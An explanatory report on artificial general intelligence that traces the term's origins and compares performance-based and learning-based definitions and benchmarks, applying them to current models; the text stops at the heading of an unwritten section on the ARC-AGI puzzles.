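# Artificial general intelligence: what it means, whether and when it is expected, and what a realistic outlook requires

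## The question and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with general intellectual ability at or above the human level, but researchers dispute what would count as one. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that some prominent computer scientists argue that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already qualify. Others doubt that any computer program ever could. Part of this disagreement is about words, since a forecaster who pictures a machine that can do office work is predicting a different event from one who pictures a machine that can found a new science. For now, this report uses the term loosely to mean a machine that can take on the full range of problems that people can, including problems its builders did not foresee.

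### Where the term came from

The ambition to build machines with general intelligence is as old as the field of AI. In 1955 the computer scientist John McCarthy and colleagues proposed a summer workshop on what they called "artificial intelligence". *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes the conjecture they planned to work from, that someone could in theory describe learning and every other part of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell announced that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

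The general problem turned out to be much harder than that, and most researchers moved to programs that did one thing. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, called this "narrow AI" and gave chess, medical diagnosis and theorem-proving as examples. A narrow program may be superb at its task, but a person usually has to reprogram it if the task or the setting changes a little (Goertzel, *Generative AI vs. AGI*, 2023). *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) argues that in narrow AI the intelligence that solves the problem is largely the programmer's.

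The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud asked what would happen to military deterrence if factories and armies could run without people, so he defined AGI by its ability to replace them. Such systems would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs a human mind. They would not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

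The phrase reached the research community through a later book, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006), and a series of conferences. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 the book's provisional title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* also credits Peter Voss, another contributor to the book.) Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards. The editors had considered "strong AI", which was already used for much the same idea, but its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to people who had built a program like the chess champion Deep Blue. "Strong AI" was also the philosopher John Searle's label for a thesis about whether programs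 have minds.

From the start, the term implied a criticism of the rest of the field. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it appealed to researchers who thought their colleagues had lost sight of the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that separated people doing meaningful work from everyone else. She points out that some of the supposedly narrow work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the whole field. The distinction between narrow and general AI has also become harder to apply. In 2023 Goertzel still classed language models as narrow, while conceding that their range of tasks is broad compared with any one person's.

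### Possibility, missing discoveries and dates

Arguments about AGI often mix up three questions: whether such a machine is possible, what people still have to discover to build one, and when they will build it.

McCarthy's conjecture is only about possibility. It holds that a precise enough description of intelligence exists in principle, which could be true even if nobody has that description or is close to finding it. Pennachin and Goertzel also defended possibility when they compared AGI with a perpetual motion machine. Well-established physical laws strongly imply that perpetual motion is impossible, they argued, whereas AGI "appears by all known science to be quite possible". When they went on to call it "merely an engineering problem", though a very difficult one, they moved from whether AGI is possible to what building it would take. Aeroplanes were as physically possible in 1700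 as in 1903, but people in 1700 lacked a light engine and a way to control a machine in the air. They could not have learned this from an argument about physical possibility.

Opinions differ widely on what is missing. One camp thinks very little is, and that scaling, meaning more computing power, data and training of the present kind, will be enough. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, thinks the bottlenecks now are the number of examples a system needs before it can do something new and the energy it uses in the process. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, think AGI needs something more basic, a general theory of intelligence that covers both people and computers, and that no such theory exists. The physicist David Deutsch has no doubt that AGI is possible but thinks nobody can build it until the theory of knowledge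 advances.

When to expect AGI depends heavily on that second answer. If nothing is missing, the date depends on money, chips and time, and a forecaster can at least extend trends in all three. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, any date is partly a guess about when someone will have it. Simon and Newell anticipated general machines in 1958, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, predicted machines that would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car. They were wrong about the timing by decades. That is a reason to distrust their sense of how much remained to be found, but it is only weak evidence against the possibility of AGI.

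Settling on one definition would narrow the disagreement without ending it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing, even when they define AGI the same way.

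### How language models and agents work

Most of the current argument concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a very large arrangement of simple calculating units in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights determine what the network does with its input. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights, so programmers do not write them by hand.

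The first stage is pre-training. Developers feed the network a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that word, −ln *p*. If the probability was 0.2, the error is about 1.6; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Because grammar, facts and styles of argument, among other things, help to predict text, the network develops internal features that reflect them. The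 resulting network, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives but is not yet good at following instructions.

Developers fix that in post-training. They may train the base model further on examples of good answers, which is still imitation. Reinforcement learning instead rewards or penalises answers the model produces, and adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The reward can reflect the preferences of human judges, or it can come from a check that a computer can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. The second kind of reward matters for later arguments because the training data need not contain a worked solution, as long as a computer can recognise a right answer.

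This kind of training also produced what developers call reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering and so spend more computation on harder problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without the extra steps answered "a sugar cube" and gave a justification for each line. A reasoning system listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. Before 2025, most improvement came from larger models and more pre-training, but a growing share has since come from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

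An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools, such as a web browser, a memory store and a computer for running programs. A user states a goal in ordinary language. The model writes a plan and a first action, the software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next action. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the software stops it. The agent can store notes and read them later, but the model's weights usually do not change until developers train it again.

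As of December 2026, the leading systems converse in many languages, write and debug software, answer graduate-level science questions and carry out long tasks as agents with limited supervision. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. At the end of that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most experts agreed that AI could not solve mathematical problems that call for novel insight. Their list of weaknesses also included false statements, simple errors that derail long projects, and household work by robots. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that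 the company wrote out its results in full in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

### Three accounts of how people come to know something

Whether systems like these lack anything essential depends partly on what it takes to create knowledge, and philosophers disagree about that. For example, suppose a woman in Norway wants to know why winter follows summer.

According to the oldest account, she uses *induction*, which means inferring general claims or future events from observed instances. Her records show that every June has been warm and every December cold, so she concludes that the pattern holds every year and expects the next December to be cold too. Records from many countries show that the warm months in each place are those when the midday sun is highest and, away from the equator, the days are longest. She generalises from these records to a law that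 connects warmth with the height of the sun. Generalising from astronomers' observations in the same way gives the regular motion of the Earth, which explains the law. On this view, knowledge starts from what people observe, and each further instance gives the generalisation more support.

*Bayesian updating* turns support into arithmetic. The woman begins with several hypotheses and a probability for each, and revises the probabilities as evidence arrives. Say she gives 70% to the idea that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, and 30% to the idea that the Earth's axis is tilted, so that each half of the globe leans towards the Sun for part of the year. Then she learns that July is midwinter in Australia. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the tilt:

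P(tilt | evidence) = P(evidence | tilt) × P(tilt) ÷ P(evidence)

If the tilt causes the seasons, she should expect Australia to have opposite seasons, say with probability 0.95. If distance is the cause, opposite seasons would be very surprising, say with probability 0.05. Her confidence in the tilt therefore rises from 30% to 0.95 × 0.3 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7), or about 89%.

A hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. For this reason, according to Gizmodo, the statistician I. J. Good, a Bayesian who did not believe in God, gave God's existence a small positive probability. The rule also needs a list of hypotheses to work on. In the most ambitious version, which Bennett describes when discussing a mathematical model of an ideal agent, the list contains every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and those with shorter programs start with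 higher probabilities. No computer can do this calculation exactly, but approximations exist.

The philosopher Karl Popper described the growth of knowledge as *conjecture and criticism*, and rejected the idea that knowledge is built up from observations. The woman starts with the problem of why it gets cold in winter, and guesses that the Earth moves away from the Sun. Then she looks for what is wrong with the guess. If distance were the cause, the whole Earth should be cold at the same time, but December is summer in Australia. The Earth is also nearest the Sun in early January. So she drops the guess and tries another, that the Earth's axis is tilted by about 23 degrees. This explains the opposite seasons. It also implies things she had not set out to explain, such as weeks of unbroken daylight near the poles in summer, which she can go and check. If the tilt explanation survives every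 criticism that she and others can devise, they keep it provisionally as the best they have. They do not regard it as proved, and in Popper's view they have not shown it to be probable either.

The news from Australia has a different role in each account. The inductivist treats it as a further instance from which a wider generalisation can start. The Bayesian uses it to move probability from one hypothesis to another. For Popper, it refutes the first guess but doesn't supply the idea of a tilted axis, which someone has to imagine before any observation can test it.

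## Definitions by what a system can do

Most forecasters, and the companies trying to build AGI, define it by performance. They pick a set of tasks, say how well a machine must do them, and sometimes cap its cost. Because these definitions don't depend on how the machine works inside, people who disagree about the nature of minds can share one. But the tasks and standards vary so much that a system can meet one definition and fall far short of another.

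### Work as the yardstick

The best-known definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a worker to guide every step. "Most" could mean most tasks, most working hours or most wages, and a machine that did all the world's office work but no physical work might meet the definition by wages but not by hours. The charter also doesn't specify whether "humans" means typical workers or the best ones. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition in their review of forecasts, but they only require AGI to match people and put little weight on autonomy. OpenAI now relies less on the term. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes them as a shift of attention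 from a future AGI towards the present.

Katja Grace and colleagues, who run large surveys of AI researchers, use two stricter terms. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* becomes possible when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The two conditions are nearly the same, because occupations are made up of tasks. Yet in the 2023 survey, the median date for full automation was 69 years later than for HLMI. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of the difference to deployment, which they think full automation requires. But the survey's definition only requires that people *could* build the machines, and respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Perhaps respondents thought of more obstacles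 when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks.

A much more exact definition appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts). For the panel's spring 2026 survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

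- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is how professionals performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

In accountancy, this means the system has to do nine-tenths of the job's non-physical tasks better than an accountant who outperformed nine in ten colleagues in 2025. It has to meet the same standard in every other occupation that involves working mainly with information, including law, translation and software engineering. Without the fixed 2025 baseline, the standard would rise every year, because professionals who use AI keep getting better.

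The cost condition is looser than the one for HLMI, which has to be cheaper than people. If an accountant charges $100 for a piece of work, the system may cost up to $500 and still count, although few employers would choose it at that price. Even the institute's definition leaves room for judgement, because its forecasting question depends on whether more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

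### Fixed tests

The forecasting website Metaculus tried to remove the judgement by naming specific tests. Its "weak" version of AGI is a single system that can do four things:

- pass a text-only Turing test of the Loebner Silver Prize type, in which judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which;
- solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun (in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", what is too big?);
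- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The "strong" version, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and the judges try to unmask the machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, which requires a robot. It must score at least 75% in each of an exam's 57 academic and professional subjects, average at least 90% across them, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

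Precise tests are easier to settle, but they can fail to measure what people wanted to know. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four "weak" tests as passed in February 2026, with only the Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, left. Mollick credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, but Metaculus requires one system to pass every test. A newer model could surely manage all three. However, the SAT condition also limits how many past exams a model may have trained on, and a model trained on much of the internet has very probably seen more than ten. Read strictly, the condition might exclude systems that can now prove new theorems. If a model finished Montezuma's Revenge tomorrow, "weak AGI" would have arrived with little change in what AI can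 do for anyone.

### From levels to a score out of 100

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed several levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. Their *Levels of AGI*, which *AGI Defined* summarises, rated systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. An "emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" one reaches the median of skilled adults, and the higher levels require reaching the 90th percentile, reaching the 99th, and outperforming everyone. The researchers rated the leading models of 2023 as "emerging", but they did not supply a set of tests for rating new systems.

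*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. To make that measurable, the paper draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. The theory grew out of studies in which psychologists gave large numbers of people many different mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. It arranges abilities in three layers, with general ability at the top, a small number of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those.

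Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this scheme into ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100. They then divided each domain's points among narrower abilities and described tasks that test each one. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. In one test of understanding what other people know, the system must judge whether a shopper who picks up a sealed can of mouldy crisps knows about the mould. Adaptation tests include a card-sorting game in which the player must infer the rule from only simple feedback. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, earned every point for deduction, understanding others and planning, half the points for induction, and none for adaptation, for a total of 7 out of 10.

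| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

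An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still listed only these two models in August 2026, so nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 system.

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and nothing for storing new memories. The storage tasks are ordinary ones, such as recalling an address mentioned earlier that day or summarising the ending of a novel draft from the day before. Developers often compensate by giving the model a long record of past work each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

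The score measures only mental ability, not physical skills or specialised professional knowledge, so a system with 100 points might still be unable to do many jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, a definition OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, because the iPhone has earned billions and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent.

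### What an average hides

Suppose a system scores 0.8 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 0.8 + 0) ÷ 10 = 0.72. Its geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which is 0 because one score is 0. The better summary depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that it mostly can't. Reasoning depends on working memory, for instance, and learning depends on lasting storage, so a missing ability limits the others. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

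M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

At *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. With the earlier scores, this lowers GPT-5's overall result from 58% to about 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

The direction of that correction is persuasive, but its size is partly an artefact of how zeros are handled. A true zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish a millionth from a hundredth, yet if GPT-5's zero were replaced with one hundredth, its current scores would give a geometric mean of about 39% and a combined figure of about 36%.

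Fourati also simulates a model that differs from GPT-5 only in its memory storage score, which rises from 0% to 30%. The arithmetic mean rises by three points, while the geometric mean, on the current scores, rises from about 15% to about 54%. So two people using the same test results could describe the same improvement as a small step or as nearly half of the remaining distance to 100%.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a system with 90 points overall and none for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend that people report the ten scores alongside the total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's successor to *Levels of AGI*, has no total. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge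 and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. For each faculty, an evaluator would give the same wide range of private tests to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then record the share of those adults the system beats.

On this account, a system that falls below the human median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half of the people in the sample in each faculty, which is a demanding standard that few people would meet. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them. They are related, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be about one in 11 (assuming normally distributed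 scores).

Burnell and colleagues have not yet scored any real system, and their three published profiles are hypothetical. They found too few good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to create the missing ones. The same machine may also score differently under the two frameworks. Burnell and colleagues would assess a whole system with its built-in tools, so a model that keeps notes in a file might do well on memory, though they acknowledge the objection that a person doesn't become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat the file as hiding the model's lack of memory.

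### The claim that AGI already exists

If the standard is an ordinary person rather than an ideal one, machines may already have met it. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* made this claim about an earlier generation of language models. It compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow and unreliable. The most careful recent version of the claim is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* commentary by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist.

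Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They think that no sharp line separates general intelligence from its absence, but that people can recognise clear cases. We infer that other people understand things from their conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without examining their brains, and Chen and colleagues argue that the same evidence should count for a machine.

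Chen and colleagues sort that evidence into three levels, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which general intelligence can't require because very few people achieve it. As evidence for the lowest level, human judges in a March 2025 Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans, according to the extract in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). Chen and colleagues conclude that the leading models have reached the first two levels. They could now cite the Navier–Stokes proof, which came seven months later, as evidence for the third.

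They also answer common objections. To the objection that current models need a user to set them a task, they reply that the Oracle of Delphi also answered only when asked. Models have no bodies, but they argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked sensibly over the radio. They accept that models learn from far more examples than a child does, but point out that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one.

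Several philosophers disagreed in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Daniel Story argued that the commentary shifts its definition, starting with nearly everything humans can do mentally and then dismissing abilities that machines lack, such as controlling a body, as an "anthropocentric bias", although the definition was human-centred from the start. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related complaint, that Chen and colleagues slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term with its own history. No current system comes close to Gubrud's 1997 standard for AGI, which included running factories and armies without people.

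Story's point seems right, and it applies to more than bodies. The chess comparison answers the complaint that models learn slowly, but not the objection that GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, because either chess master could learn bridge next year and remember it. Remembering what one learned yesterday is a cognitive task that nearly everyone can do.

Will Conner, another commenter, thought a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in new situations, and found the Oracle comparison much too hasty. The disagreement is largely about which definition to use, since OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition, unlike Chen and colleagues.

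The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to defining intelligence by performance. In principle, an enormous look-up table could hold a good reply to every possible typed conversation and pass any conversational test without being intelligent, so intelligence can't consist in producing good output. Maudlin thinks we are right to infer intelligence from another person's behaviour because we know a human brain produced it, and that we lack this background knowledge about machines. His argument works against performance as an account of what intelligence is, but it is weaker against performance as a definition of AGI for forecasters and governments, because a look-up table that could do all office work would displace as many workers as an intelligent machine that could do the same.

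*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises the more mathematical objection that a model's success shows competence on the mix of tasks it has faced but does not establish generality across all possible mixes. This is true, but no human has that kind of generality either. The objection therefore counts against claims that current systems are universally capable, which Chen and colleagues do not make.

### One current model against the definitions

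Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in autumn 2026, is among the strongest models open to the public. According to *Tycho* (2026), it scored 81.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles on which the best models scored about 0.5% in March. The evidence on everyday professional work comes from its predecessors. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), Claude Fable 5 averaged 88.0% on business questions, but 50.9% when only complete answers earned credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and cheaper model, scored about the same, at 88.4% and 49.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, succeeded 80% of the time in May on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The verdicts below are therefore judgements, and some are more secure than others.

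| Definition | Does Claude Fable 5.2 meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No, if physical work counts; unproven for office work | Much of its work still needs a person to direct or finish it |
| HLMI and full automation of labour | No | "Every" includes nursing, plumbing and building |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Probably not | One weak occupation is enough to fail |
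| Metaculus "weak" | Unproven | The Atari test, and the limit on SAT exams in training |
| Metaculus "strong" | No | A robot has to assemble the model car |
| *Levels of AGI* | "Emerging", and arguably "competent" | Strong on many skilled tasks, doubtful on lasting learning |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | No published score; full marks require memory storage |
| Burnell and colleagues | Unknown | Nobody has published a profile |
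| Chen and colleagues | Yes | They already accepted weaker models |

The clearest failures involve physical work. For someone who cares only about work at a computer, the main definition left is the panel's, and there is too little evidence to judge whether the model meets it. Nobody has compared the model with top professionals in every information-based occupation, and a test of business questions is a poor substitute. An average of 88% might be higher than many professionals would score on the same questions, or higher than only a few would. The gap between 88.0% and 50.9% matters more for a definition that includes autonomy, because somebody still has to notice what is missing from an answer that is mostly right.

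## Definitions by how a system learns

A big enough look-up table could pass any conversational test, but it could not learn a new game. Some researchers therefore define intelligence by what produces good performance, especially the ability to handle new situations. They disagree about how to measure that ability and whether one scale could cover every kind of mind.

### Success across all computable environments

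The most general definition comes from Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with a new observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one of the paper's examples, someone tosses two coins, and the agent wins them if it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the agent does best by always guessing one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

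Their formula adds up an agent's success in every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe, provided its rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A trillion zeros in a row have a low K, because a short loop can print them, while a long random string has a high one.
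- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence is the best bet. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests reward the simpler answer, and Legg and Hutter's weights likewise reward agents that prefer simpler hypotheses.

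The chess computer Deep Blue does badly on this measure. It excels at chess, a fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, and fails nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because that program can exploit some regularity in almost any environment.

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, since no general procedure finds the shortest program for everything. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore estimated it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more strictly on the "reference machine" that runs it. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expected to be small for any reasonable machine. But each bit doubles or halves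 a weight, so a difference of 100 bits can change it by a factor of 2^100.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the choice of reference machine can greatly change an agent's score. Leike and Hutter showed how to design a machine that gives most of the weight to a world where any agent that acts never receives another reward. On that machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, scores close to zero on another machine. These machines are contrived, and one could try to exclude them by requiring a "natural" machine, but Leike and Hutter knew of no successful definition of "natural". They concluded that the theory is relative to the choice of machine.

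*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the rest almost completely determines the score. This seems a serious fault in a measure of AGI, because offices and laboratories are not simple environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

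### Skill and what it cost to acquire

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. He argues that developers can produce skill at a known task by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying unlimited practice. Neither method necessarily makes the system better at a new task.

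Suppose two systems start out knowing equally little about a card game, and both learn to win 60% of their matches against the same opponents. One needs 50 practice games and the other needs five million. On Chollet's definition, the first system is much more intelligent because it reached the same skill with far less experience. A third system might need no practice if a programmer had written the winning strategy into it, but its skill would then come from the programmer's intelligence.

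OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, gained its skill through the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice and beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

The definition also takes account of how far a task departs from what the system practised. Chollet calls this *generalisation difficulty*:

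GD = H(solution | training solution) ÷ H(solution)

H is the length of the shortest program, the same quantity as K above. The denominator is the length of the shortest program that solves the real task. The numerator is how much of that program someone would still have to write if they already had the shortest program that succeeded in practice. If the practice program works unchanged, the difficulty is 0. Chollet gives the example of a system that learns to label points on a line. In practice it sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". That rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stored both practice points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right. In outline, Chollet's measure divides this difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, and averages the result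 over many tasks.

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of measuring every possible mind on one scale. He argues that human intellect is specialised, as human bodies are. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they are bad at finding the longest route and can hardly navigate in four dimensions. So a system is general only relative to some range of tasks, and for AGI he chooses the range that people can handle. This avoids giving most of the weight to tiny artificial worlds, but someone has to decide which tasks matter, and Chollet accepts that the choice is subjective.

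He offers the definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A sixty-year-old surgeon may well learn new skills more slowly than a student, but most patients would still prefer the surgeon. Skill matters more for judging which jobs a machine can do today, while learning efficiency matters more for predicting how it will cope with a job that nobody has prepared it for. Some researchers think learning efficiency is the main thing current systems lack.

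### Adaptation and the artificial scientist

Pei Wang, another long-standing AGI researcher, defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. His reasoning system, NARS, is designed on the assumption that it will never have enough knowledge, time or memory to be certain. As Bennett describes it, NARS draws provisional conclusions from incomplete evidence and revises them as more arrives. AIXI is almost the opposite, since its calculations would need unlimited computing power. For Wang, coping with insufficient resources is part of intelligence, so a machine that could try every possibility would not need intelligence.

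Bennett builds on Wang's definition and objects to both Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's. Whether a program succeeds depends partly on the hardware or body that carries out its instructions and the world in which it acts, so the same program may fail in a different body or world. Bennett therefore thinks it is a mistake to attribute intelligence to software alone, which he calls "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. Leike and Hutter's result supports him, because they changed an agent's score from one extreme to the other without changing the agent.

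Under Bennett's alternative, one whole system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more, and an AGI is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" would have to set priorities, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gaining knowledge against using it. (Deutsch's standard, the ability to create new explanations, is also modelled on science.) The comparison is hard to use in practice because neither system counts as more adaptable if each can do something the other can't, as is usually the case when people compare a language model with a person.

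### The ARC-AGI puzzles and games

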